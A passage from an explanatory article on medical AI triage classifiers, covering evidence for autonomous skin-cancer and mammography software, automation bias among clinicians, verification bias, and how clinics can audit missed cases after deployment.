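In the 2023 study, DERM was slightly more sensitive than the dermatologists, but its negative result was no stronger evidence because it called far fewer healthy people negative. The negative likelihood ratios were 0.09 for DERM and 0.08 for the dermatologists. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports the other study, and several of its authors worked for Skin Analytics. Its sensitivities are consistent with detecting 63 and 65 of 67 cancers,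 so the difference between DERM and the remote dermatologists may be only two patients. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists, but noted that neither study tested whether the two were equivalent.

Skin Analytics also reported that its software had 97% sensitivity for all cancers and 95% for melanoma in routine NHS use. The company had data on 85,955 lesions, but NICE found that only 27,747 had been assessed with a recent version of the software and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity.

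Researchers have also argued in journals about missing outcomes. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) described 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals and calculated accuracy from 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes. In a commentary under the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that the algorithm had changed partway through and criticised the study for possible bias. In their *Response*, Thomas and colleagues accepted that the criticism about missing outcomes was partly correct but said it did not substantially undermine the results. They noted that the data included more than 1,100 confirmed cancers and that later monitoring of about 30,000 lesions still met their targets.

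A few missed cancers among patients with no confirmed outcome could lower DERM's true sensitivity. Suppose DERM caught 97% of 1,100 confirmed cancers and missed 33. If another 6,000 patients had no confirmed outcome, and 0.5% of them had a cancer that DERM had cleared, there would be 30 more misses and the true sensitivity would be about 94%. A large number of confirmed cancers makes the estimate more precise, but it cannot correct for cancers that nobody has found.

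The company's targets at least differ by type of cancer. Thomas and colleagues required at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, which rarely does. NICE's committee wanted more evidence on accuracy and the effect on dermatologists' workload.

### How much work DERM saves

Thomas and colleagues reported specificities of 70 to 73%, which would let DERM clear about two thirds of the lesions it assesses. But in that study, a second reader overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges. The dermatologists doing these second reads may have been too cautious, or they may have seen things the software could not assess. Either way, most of the promised saving depends on removing the second read.

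NICE's external reviewers estimated that if DERM alone had 95% sensitivity, adding a professional's review would raise it to about 98%. Among 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, that would reduce missed cancers from 3 to about 1. At 70% specificity, the professional would check about 660 discharges and send roughly 260 to 330 of them for further assessment. NICE puts the price of a remote review by NHS staff at £8.20, so the reviews alone would cost about £3,000 per extra cancer found. With the company's own second reader, at £17 per review, that would rise to about £6,200. These sums seem modest for finding a melanoma early, but they exclude the further assessments, which may well cost more.

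Clearing lesions without a second reader doesn't necessarily save money. DERM costs £30 per referral, far more than the £8.20 review it replaces, so any saving has to come from fewer appointments and biopsies. NICE considered DERM potentially cost-effective compared with seeing every patient in person, but was less certain about the comparison with a well-run remote dermatology service. About 25% of lesions on the pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails.

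HealthDay reports autumn 2026 results from two hospital sites under a policy with no second reader. The software was probably DERM, since DERM has the same class of certification and Thomas also led this study. If about 6% of patients had cancer, the shares it marked for discharge (37% and 32%) imply a specificity of roughly 35 to 40%. That is close to the 42% Skin Analytics assumed in its economic model and far below the 70 to 73% in the earlier study.

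After exclusions, the software discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 of the 8,391 patients. HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare, without giving a number, and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up. If 0.2% of the discharged patients had cancer, as the company's predictive value suggests, that would be about 5 people. At 0.5%, which is closer to the journal studies, it would be 10 to 13. Either number could be called rare, and the follow-up may have been too short to detect slow-growing cancers.

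The researchers estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing everyone in person, a 62% gain in capacity. Much of that gain probably comes from remote review rather than from letting the software act alone, because the remote dermatologists could presumably have discharged many of the software's cases too. The best evidence for the software is that 12% of patients went on to routine follow-up, compared with 27% under standard remote dermatology.

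### Screening mammograms that still get one reader

Breast screening programmes have tested software on far larger numbers of women, but the best-known studies reduced human reading of low-risk mammograms without eliminating it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The control group had two readers for every mammogram and no software.

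Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. No one was cleared on the software's result alone, so the 44% reduction implies that about one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

The most important outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of the last one. Some of these cancers grew quickly after screening, and screening missed the others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

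The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is uncertain. The plausible range for the ratio of the two rates is 0.65 to 1.18, so the software could have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that the rate would not be more than 20% higher with the software. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these differences as descriptive.

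Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously, because every extra cancer found at screening counts as a success. The reported rates imply nearly 80 more cancers at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have appeared in later years and some might never have harmed the woman, and only longer follow-up can show how many belong to each group.

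AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using the software to ease radiologists' workload, but they do not justify removing the remaining reader from low-scoring mammograms. Doing so would save about as much work again, but the trial's interval cancer rate reflects the cancers those readers found. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the result came from the triage.

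PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, also had two radiologists independently review every woman's images, whether or not they used the software, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The software's normal tag may have led them to look more quickly. AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings* reports that 17.9% of recalled women in the software group had cancer, compared with 14.9% in the other group.

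Eisemann and colleagues designed PRAIM to measure detection and recall rates. Those rates can show that radiologists found more cancer with the software, but not how many cancers a programme would miss if it cleared every mammogram the software tagged as normal. Vara could also update its algorithms during the study, as it would in ordinary use, so the accuracy of the tag may have changed.

### Objections about who gets cleared, and for what

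NICE requires a professional to review people with black or brown skin because there is little evidence on them. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, and the two studies by Marsden and colleagues included almost no one with black skin. Skin Analytics reported that DERM had missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin, but with so few cases, that is weak reassurance. Even if DERM had caught 10 out of 10 cancers, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 74%.

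The company replies that clinicians also do worse with these patients, and that doctors more often put them on routine waiting lists, where they can wait up to a year. This is a good reason not to assume that human review is safe, but it doesn't show that the software is safer. Until there is more data, using both at least gives each a chance to catch what the other misses.

Another objection is that a classifier checks only for the disease it was built to detect, while a clinician may notice others. In an editorial published with the IDx-DR trial, the ophthalmologist Pearse Keane and the cardiologist Eric Topol asked how software that detects only diabetic retinopathy would handle patients with other, more severe retinal disease. Clinical experts raised a similar concern with NICE about DERM, which recognises only a limited set of benign and pre-cancerous lesions. A dermatologist can diagnose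 and treat psoriasis at the same appointment, but a patient whose cancer is ruled out by software has to wait for another one.

The experts told NICE that this could delay treatment and move work from the urgent clinic to the routine one without freeing up any dermatologists. They also said that a dermatologist seeing a patient in person can check the rest of the skin for other cancers, but admitted that clinics are currently too busy to do this. The fall in routine follow-up at the two 2026 sites suggests that the extra work may be smaller than they feared, although some discharged patients could have gone back to their GPs.

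Some patients also have reservations. In an evaluation that NICE cites, the 21 people interviewed were highly satisfied, especially with the speed of the service, but some said that a professional's review was important to them. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred an appointment in person and worried that people who did not trust a discharge by software would return to their GP. At the two 2026 sites, 86% of patients consented to a decision by the software alone, but a clinic has to keep enough clinicians for those who decline.

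Keane and Topol also questioned whether IDx-DR was autonomous, since somebody still has to take the photographs. They called the trial a milestone but thought it was small, and worried that excluding 40 participants from the analysis could have affected its results. The device's supporters could reply that many patients would otherwise have no examination. When the FDA authorized the device, one of the agency's directors noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

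Suppose 120 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs referral. If only half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor, and the doctors never miss a case, they find about 60 of the 120. IDx-DR would find about 105 if primary care clinics tested all 1,000. But if it replaced eye examinations for patients who already had them, it would miss about 13% of the cases those doctors would have found.

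## What clinicians do with the cases the classifier flags

If negative results are cleared automatically, clinicians are left to sort out the false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the example classifier flags 365 of 1,000 people, and a clinician has to distinguish the 95 who are ill from the 270 who are not. Clinicians' accuracy may differ between flagged cases and others, because they know about the flag and see a different mix of cases. The earlier calculations mostly used the same accuracy for both.

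When clinicians accept a wrong suggestion from software, an error called automation bias, they leave the false alarm uncorrected. After many false alarms, they may instead start dismissing alerts, including correct ones, and send home patients who have the condition.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures are not compared with unaided reading, so part of each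 gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy rather than wrong ones reducing it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a 2025 experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without software that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the software and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers at each level of experience, one unusually cautious person could change the result a lot.

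One randomised experiment more closely resembles a triage policy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram already carried the marks of a first reader, which was either commercial software or one of five other radiologists, chosen at random. The four radiologists could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own.

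The radiologists did not correct about half of the false alarms (201 of 394, counting those from software and people together). This proportion is approximate because the published counts and percentages do not match exactly. The software alone had a specificity of 71.5%, and the radiologists' review raised it only to 79.5%. When a person read first, the final specificity was 83.6%.

If clinicians corrected only half of the example classifier's false positives and kept all its true positives, the patients still flagged would include 135 healthy people and 95 who are ill. The positive predictive value would rise from 26% to 41%, still far too low to confirm a diagnosis when a good further test is available.

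When the first reading was wrong, though, the radiologists' odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the software. They seem to have given too much weight to any first opinion, not especially to a computer's. They also corrected some errors more readily than others, rejecting 63% of the software's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

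Software can also change how clinicians manage a patient without changing how they grade the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study with radiology residents, reports that in 19.4% of the cases the residents had graded correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. A study that records only how clinicians grade images would not detect this.

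### Dismissing a correct alert

At 1% prevalence, 97% of the example classifier's flags are false. A clinician who dismissed every flag would miss every case but still be right 97% of the time, so clinicians learn from everyday use to ignore the classifier.

The radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study dismissed 13 correct marks from the software and none from a colleague. Most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

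The same thing may happen in routine screening. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of nearly 55,000 women, radiologists discussed every mammogram that a human reader or the software had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by radiologists but a smaller share of those flagged by the software, even though the software outperformed the human readers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the results raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with the software's wrong flags and too seldom with its correct ones.

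Alerts can become a large burden on hospital wards. Epic, which makes electronic health record systems, supplies a score that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the score with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The score reached the alert level in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the score missed 67% of all patients with sepsis. The study did not measure how many alerts staff would ignore. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so these figures describe an older version.

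District doctors in Vietnam overruled more than half of the flags raised by X-ray software. Innes, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, followed a programme in which the doctors and the software both read 24,945 chest X-rays, and the doctors decided who got an Xpert test. The software flagged 2,105 X-rays that the doctors did not, and none of the people in those X-rays had the test because of the software's flag.

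Some of these dismissals were probably right, such as those where the software had flagged an object on the patient's chest as disease. But nobody tested these people, so we don't know how many had tuberculosis. Over nine months, as doctors received training and agreed with the software more often, confirmed cases rose from 858 to 2,112 per 100,000 X-rays. This suggests some of the early dismissals were mistakes, although new clinics also joined then and may have had sicker patients.

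### GEMINI: senior readers and 1,345 flags

The clinicians in a Scottish breast screening study corrected false alarms much better than those in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the study, called GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's result. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas outlined. Some of the researchers worked for the software's makers, but only the health service and university team could access the workspace where the analysis took place.

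The software flagged 1,345 women (12.4%) whom the human readers had passed. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the number found by about 10%.

| Time spent on the review | Flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
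| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Only one flag in 122 led to a cancer diagnosis, but one in five of the women recalled had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. The senior readers had removed nearly all the false alarms. Based on the times in the table, the reviews took 5 to 18 hours in total for each of the two or three people present. That seems little time for finding 11 cancers, though four were early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm.

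The senior readers had information that the software lacked. In 54% of the dismissed cases, they compared the mammogram with the woman's earlier ones and saw no notable change. Sossavi and colleagues' radiologists had no earlier images, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The GEMINI readers also knew that their colleagues had already passed every woman on the list, which probably made them more willing to dismiss a flag.

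The senior readers may have dismissed flags too readily. Three-year follow-up results for the 1,290 women whose flags they dismissed are not yet available. If 11 of those women (fewer than one in 100) had cancer, the readers would have dismissed half of the extra cancers that the software found.

de Vries and colleagues also simulated a policy in which the software replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman need not return. Combined with the extra review, this would cut human readings by up to 31% and leave the recall rate almost unchanged. But the simulation used decisions that readers had made on ordinary lists, and it assumed that they would read a shorter, harder list in the same way.

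### A list without the easy negatives

When a classifier removes people who are clearly healthy, clinicians see a larger share of sick patients, and the healthy people who remain look more like sick ones. Suppose a clinician reading all 1,000 people in the example group has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and so wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy people. If all 45 are among the 270 healthy people the classifier also flagged, the clinician's specificity on the flagged list is only 83%, although no decision about any patient has changed. A clinic that assumed 95% specificity would expect 13 or 14 false positives instead of 45.

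Clinicians may also judge cases differently when disease is more common among them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used old Swedish mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers with 98% specificity. Three other radiologists, who did not know that half the women had cancer, read the same mammograms and found 81% of the cancers with 67% specificity. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to call a mammogram suspicious. The comparison is rough because the new readers were different people, had no earlier images and knew that no woman would be recalled because of their readings. Also, few triaged lists would contain close to 50% cancer.

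It is sensible for clinicians to be somewhat less strict with flagged cases, because disease is more common among them. With the benefit and harm used earlier, accepting one more percentage point of false positives at 10% prevalence was worthwhile only if sensitivity rose by at least three points. On the flagged list, where 26% of patients are ill, a rise of about one point is enough. But disease is more common on the list because of the flags, so a clinician who becomes less strict and also treats each flag as a further reason for suspicion counts the same evidence twice.

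Six weeks later, the Swedish study's radiologists read the mammograms again with software set for ordinary screening. Their specificity rose to 86%, but their sensitivity fell to 75%. After seeing the software's result, they changed 168 readings from positive to negative, and 57 of those readings were of women with cancer. They changed only 6 from negative to positive. Automation bias can therefore also lead clinicians to miss disease, when they accept the software's false negatives.

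### When agreement with the score becomes confirmation

Clinicians can also use a triage score for a purpose its developers did not intend. For *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (2026), Phillips, Galvan and colleagues interviewed staff, local doctors and residents about the X-ray software in the Manila tuberculosis project described earlier. Staff were clear that the software was for screening and that Xpert had to confirm the disease, but they also described the software as a second opinion. They took a matching score and heatmap as confirmation of their own view and felt more confident, and they looked more carefully when they disagreed with the software.

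One staff member called the software "a very good assistance" in deciding whether to treat. The project could refer people for treatment based on their X-ray and symptoms, without a positive laboratory test, so a score meant for deciding who gets tested could also influence who gets treated.

A radiologist's agreement with the classifier's score is weaker evidence of tuberculosis than it may seem. Carnimeo and colleagues report that in the Manila project, Xpert was positive in 16% of the people tested after a flag. If the radiologists there were as accurate as those in Zambia, and their errors were independent of the software's, their agreement would raise the probability of tuberculosis to about 44%. But the radiologists and the software use the same X-ray and share some errors, so the figure would probably be lower.

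When the software flagged an X-ray that looked normal to a radiologist in Manila, the radiologist sometimes ticked the suggested finding "even though I don't agree". A doctor who later read the form would see two independent opinions in agreement, when the finding was only the software's.

Phillips and colleagues warn of a significant risk that clinicians will use the software to confirm tuberculosis, but they did not count how often this happened. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, suggests how it could happen. AI sometimes made the residents more confident without changing how they graded a mammogram or giving them new evidence from the image, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

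### What deferral costs patients

Passing a flagged case to a clinician is safer than treating on the flag, but it still has downsides. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* lists anxiety, biopsies of harmless lumps and unnecessary treatment among the harms of false-positive mammograms. In GEMINI, 44 women without cancer had further investigation so that the programme could find 11 more cancers. This ratio of four to one was about the same as in the centre's routine screening.

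A classifier can flag more people than the follow-up test has capacity for. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* describes a Nigerian programme that tried a low cut-off score at its first eight events. About 43% of people, or 96 a day, needed a tuberculosis test because of their score or symptoms, but the machines could run only 32 tests. More than 35% of the samples had to go elsewhere or wait longer than the 48-hour target.

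Another 15% of those who needed a test could not cough up any sputum. In the Manila project, laboratories tested 98% of the samples, but that figure excludes people who could not produce one.

In Vietnam, far more people missed the second test, mostly because doctors did not order it. Three months into the programme, 72.5% of people above the software's cut-off had not had Xpert, and after nine months 56.6% still had not. If 56.6% of the people flagged by the example classifier missed the confirmatory test at random, the combined sensitivity of the two tests would fall from 85.5% to 37%. The loss of sensitivity in Vietnam was probably smaller, since doctors presumably tested the people who looked most ill.

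Some people screened in Manila told Phillips and colleagues that quick triage results shortened the time they spent in fear and uncertainty. But a few thought the computer could detect every disease, so a low score may have reassured them about illnesses nobody had checked for.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Automation bias persists even when clinicians follow the common proposal of recording their own opinion before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study that used this order, reports that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points.

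The overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong on the cases clinicians see. At 10% prevalence, 74% of the example classifier's flags are wrong. If the same changes applied to those flags, the gain on correct flags and the loss on wrong ones would nearly cancel out, but students would do worse than without the AI.

Reading a case before seeing the classifier's result can also make good advice less useful. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists assessed 500 breast ultrasound cases. Their areas under the ROC curve were 0.73 to 0.76 unaided, 0.77 to 0.79 when they saw the software's result after giving their own opinion, and 0.80 to 0.83 when they saw it from the start. The software alone scored 0.86, so the radiologists lost accuracy by sticking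 to their first impressions. The company that made the software took part in the study, and all three radiologists gave their own opinion first in the earlier session, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

GEMINI used a stricter version of reading first, in which readers did not see the software's result until the routine decision was final. The result could then add a recall but not cancel one. This protects against false reassurance, but added about 6% to the reading work in GEMINI.

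Telling clinicians where a suggestion came from also seems to help. Sossavi and colleagues randomly either told second readers whether a person or the software had read first or withheld that information. The second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. Disclosing the source costs nothing, but the evidence comes from only four radiologists.

Raising the alert cut-off reduces false alerts. At a higher cut-off, the GEMINI software would have sent 896 cases for extra review instead of 1,345, and the senior readers would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh would have meant reviewing 449 more cases and recalling 10 more women.

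## Checking the policy after deployment

Researchers can apply the reference standard to everyone in a study. In routine use, a clinic that clears people on a negative result gives the confirmatory test only to those who test positive, so it can identify false positives but has few chances to find false negatives.

### How misses stay hidden

Suppose the example classifier is used on 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. It flags 3,650, and an error-free confirmatory test finds the disease in 950 of them. The other 50 ill people are among the 6,350 whom the classifier did not flag and the clinic did not test. If the clinic calculates sensitivity only from people whose true status it knows, it gets 950 out of 950, or 100%, and it would also get 100% for a classifier that caught only 600 of the 1,000.

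Some people with negative results get the confirmatory test anyway. Suppose 635 of them do, chosen at random, and 5 turn out to be ill. Among everyone tested, the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 99.5% and its specificity 19%, when the true figures are 95% and 70%. This error is called partial verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

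The clinic can correct for the bias by scaling up the number of misses it found. It tested a tenth of the negatives and found 5 misses, so it should estimate 50 overall, which gives the right sensitivity of 95%. But chance could easily have produced anything from 1 to 10 misses in that sample, giving a corrected sensitivity of 99% to 90%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which verification bias reverses the conclusion. Of 500 people screened for cancer, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find 5. Based on the people biopsied, the scan appears to have 91% sensitivity and 58% specificity. After correction, it has 57% sensitivity and 91% specificity. If doctors had found 2 cancers instead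 of 5 in the 40 people with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and if they had found 1, 87%.

Published sensitivity estimates can also depend on a single missed case. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus that reported 100% sensitivity after correction. The researchers had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

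Scaling up also works only if the people tested after a negative result are typical of everyone with a negative result. If doctors instead pick the 635 who look most ill and find 20 of the 50 misses, the correction gives 200 misses instead of 50, and a sensitivity of 83%. To measure its classifier's sensitivity, a clinic therefore has to choose at random which people with negative results to test.

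### How many cleared people to check

At 1% prevalence, only about 0.07% of the people the example classifier clears have the disease, so an auditor would need to check roughly 14,000 cleared people to find ten missed cases. Audits are much easier where the disease is common.

| Prevalence | Share of cleared people who are ill | Checks needed to find ten misses | Share who are ill if sensitivity falls to 85% |
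|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 13,900 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 1,270 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 150 | 17.6% |

A smaller audit can still detect a serious fall in sensitivity. Suppose a clinic with 1% prevalence checks 5,000 cleared people and stops clearing people if it finds 8 or more missed cases. If sensitivity is still 95%, the clinic should find 3 or 4 and has about a 3% chance of stopping unnecessarily. If sensitivity has fallen to 85%, it should find about 11 and will stop about 84% of the time. The audit would miss a fall to 90% more often than not.

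Even 5,000 checks can take years. Innes and colleagues list WHO's suggested uses of tuberculosis software. In one of them, a human reader checks all abnormal results and a share of normal ones, for example 10%. A clinic that tests 20,000 people a year at 1% prevalence would clear about 13,900 of them. If it checked one in ten of those cleared results, it would need more than three and a half years to reach 5,000. Several clinics could pool their audits, but a fault at one of them would then be harder to see.

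The audit also needs a very specific reference standard. If the clinic checked 14,000 cleared people with the earlier confirmatory test, which has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it would get about 280 false positives and 9 real misses. If the classifier's sensitivity fell to 85%, positive results would rise from about 290 to 305, which could easily be chance. The clinic would have to investigate every positive further, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out that invasive or expensive reference tests can be impractical or unethical to use on everyone. Having a radiologist reread the images is easier but only finds disease the radiologist can see.

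A clinic can save effort by checking more of the people who scored just below the cut-off. If the highest-scoring fifth of cleared people included 80% of the misses, checking about 3,500 of them would find ten misses. Checking only this group would overlook a fault that gives ill people very low scores, so part of the sample should still come from the rest of the cleared people.

### Waiting for missed disease to appear

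A cheaper method is to wait for other doctors to diagnose the disease. Cancer registries record diagnoses across a region or country, and a screening programme can search them for people it cleared. Breast screening programmes can count interval cancers this way, and radiologists can then look at each patient's earlier mammogram to judge whether the cancer was already visible or grew later.

Counting interval cancers can reveal misses that no audit sampled, but it takes years. At roughly the rate in the MASAI trial, 1.6 per 1,000, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect 80 interval cancers from each year's screening. Chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 63 to 98, so the programme would struggle to detect a rise of less than a fifth. It would also have to wait two years for the complete count.

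Waiting to see whether disease appears is a weaker check on a negative result than testing for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Its example is a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray of the arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of a clot appeared during follow-up. If a patient had a small clot that caused no symptoms, the scan would have been counted as a correct negative.

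Tuberculosis registers have large gaps. Innes and colleagues report that the number of people diagnosed and reported in Vietnam in 2021 was 54% below the estimated number of new cases. A programme that searched the national register for people it had cleared would therefore miss many of its errors. Waiting for missed cases to appear in a register works best for diseases that eventually cause symptoms in people who can get a diagnosis.

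### Why a cut-off does not travel

A clinic can use the earlier formulas to adjust the predictive values to its own prevalence. But milder cases, a different scanner or a newer version of the software can also change sensitivity and specificity. The clinic can't calculate the new values from a formula, so it has to measure them.

Sensitivity can fall considerably when a classifier moves from a balanced test set to a realistic mix of patients. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* describes a system of five AI agents that looks for cognitive impairment in clinical notes. The system analysed more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. Its sensitivity was 91% in a balanced set of patients, but 62% in a set where 33% had cognitive concerns, as in the hospital's real-world data. Specificity in the second set was 98%.

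A clinic that relied on the reported sensitivity of 91% would expect a patient with a negative result to have a 4% chance of impairment at 33% prevalence. With the measured sensitivity of 62%, the chance is 16%, which is too high to clear someone without considering the harm of a missed diagnosis. A positive result is right about 94% of the time. On these figures, the system is fairly good at identifying patients who need a formal assessment but poor at clearing patients.

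Prevalence alone cannot lower sensitivity, although Mass General Brigham presents the fall as an effect of realistic prevalence. HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) gives a likelier explanation, which is that the 91% came from the data the researchers had used to refine the system and the 62% from an independent set. The system had probably adapted to the first set of notes, and the patients in the second may have had less obvious signs.

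The reference standard was also uncertain. An expert reviewed 16 of the system's misses and judged that the system had been right in 7 of them. If those 16 were all of its misses, removing the 7 would raise sensitivity from 62% to about 74%. But the expert reviewed only cases in which the system and the human reviewers disagreed, so the review could not find any impairment that both had missed.

Tuberculosis programmes deal with the problem by setting local cut-offs. Innes and colleagues followed a Vietnamese programme that used a cut-off of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the manufacturer's 0.50, based on its earlier experience with the software. During the study, the researchers looked for a better cut-off. Among those that caught more than 95% of people with a positive Xpert test, they chose the one whose predictive value was closest to 20%. The best cut-offs were slightly above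 0.60.

Innes and colleagues call their figure "pseudo-sensitivity" because doctors did not systematically test people with low scores. The share of Xpert tests done on people who scored below 0.60 fell from 55% to 30% over nine months. With fewer low scorers tested, the programme had fewer chances to find cases the software had missed, so measured sensitivity could have risen even if the software had not changed. Innes and colleagues therefore warn that a shift in the best cut-off may reflect doctors' decisions as well as a change in the people screened.

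A more reliable method is to test everyone for a while, whatever their score, before choosing a cut-off. To measure sensitivity on 100 confirmed cases, the programme would need to test about 1,000 people at 10% prevalence, or 10,000 at 1%. If the software caught 95 of the 100, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be between 89% and 98%.

The programme would also have to repeat the validation. Innes and colleagues note that accuracy varies between versions of the same software. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes regular local validation and fine-tuning instead of a single study before use, but acknowledges that this may take more resources.

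### Vara's certification to report mammograms alone

In September 2026, Vara announced that its software had become the first breast AI certified to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The European certification covers examinations that the software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining examinations. The certification applies only to organised screening, not to women with symptoms, and whether programmes can use the software this way depends on national guidelines.

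The policy includes a monitoring system, ATMON, which according to Vara tracks each site's cut-off, changes in mammography equipment, daily performance, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara's announcements do not give the limits or report how well ATMON has detected real failures.

Independent evidence is still lacking on how many cancers Vara's software misses when it works alone. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the study Vara cites as an important part of its evidence, tested software that supported two radiologists. The body that certified the software must have assessed evidence for the new use, but Vara has not named that body. The certification shows that the software met a regulatory standard, but it does not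 establish the miss rate.

Vara also says ATMON provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The Next Web reports that this requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so nobody has yet tested Vara's claim against that requirement.

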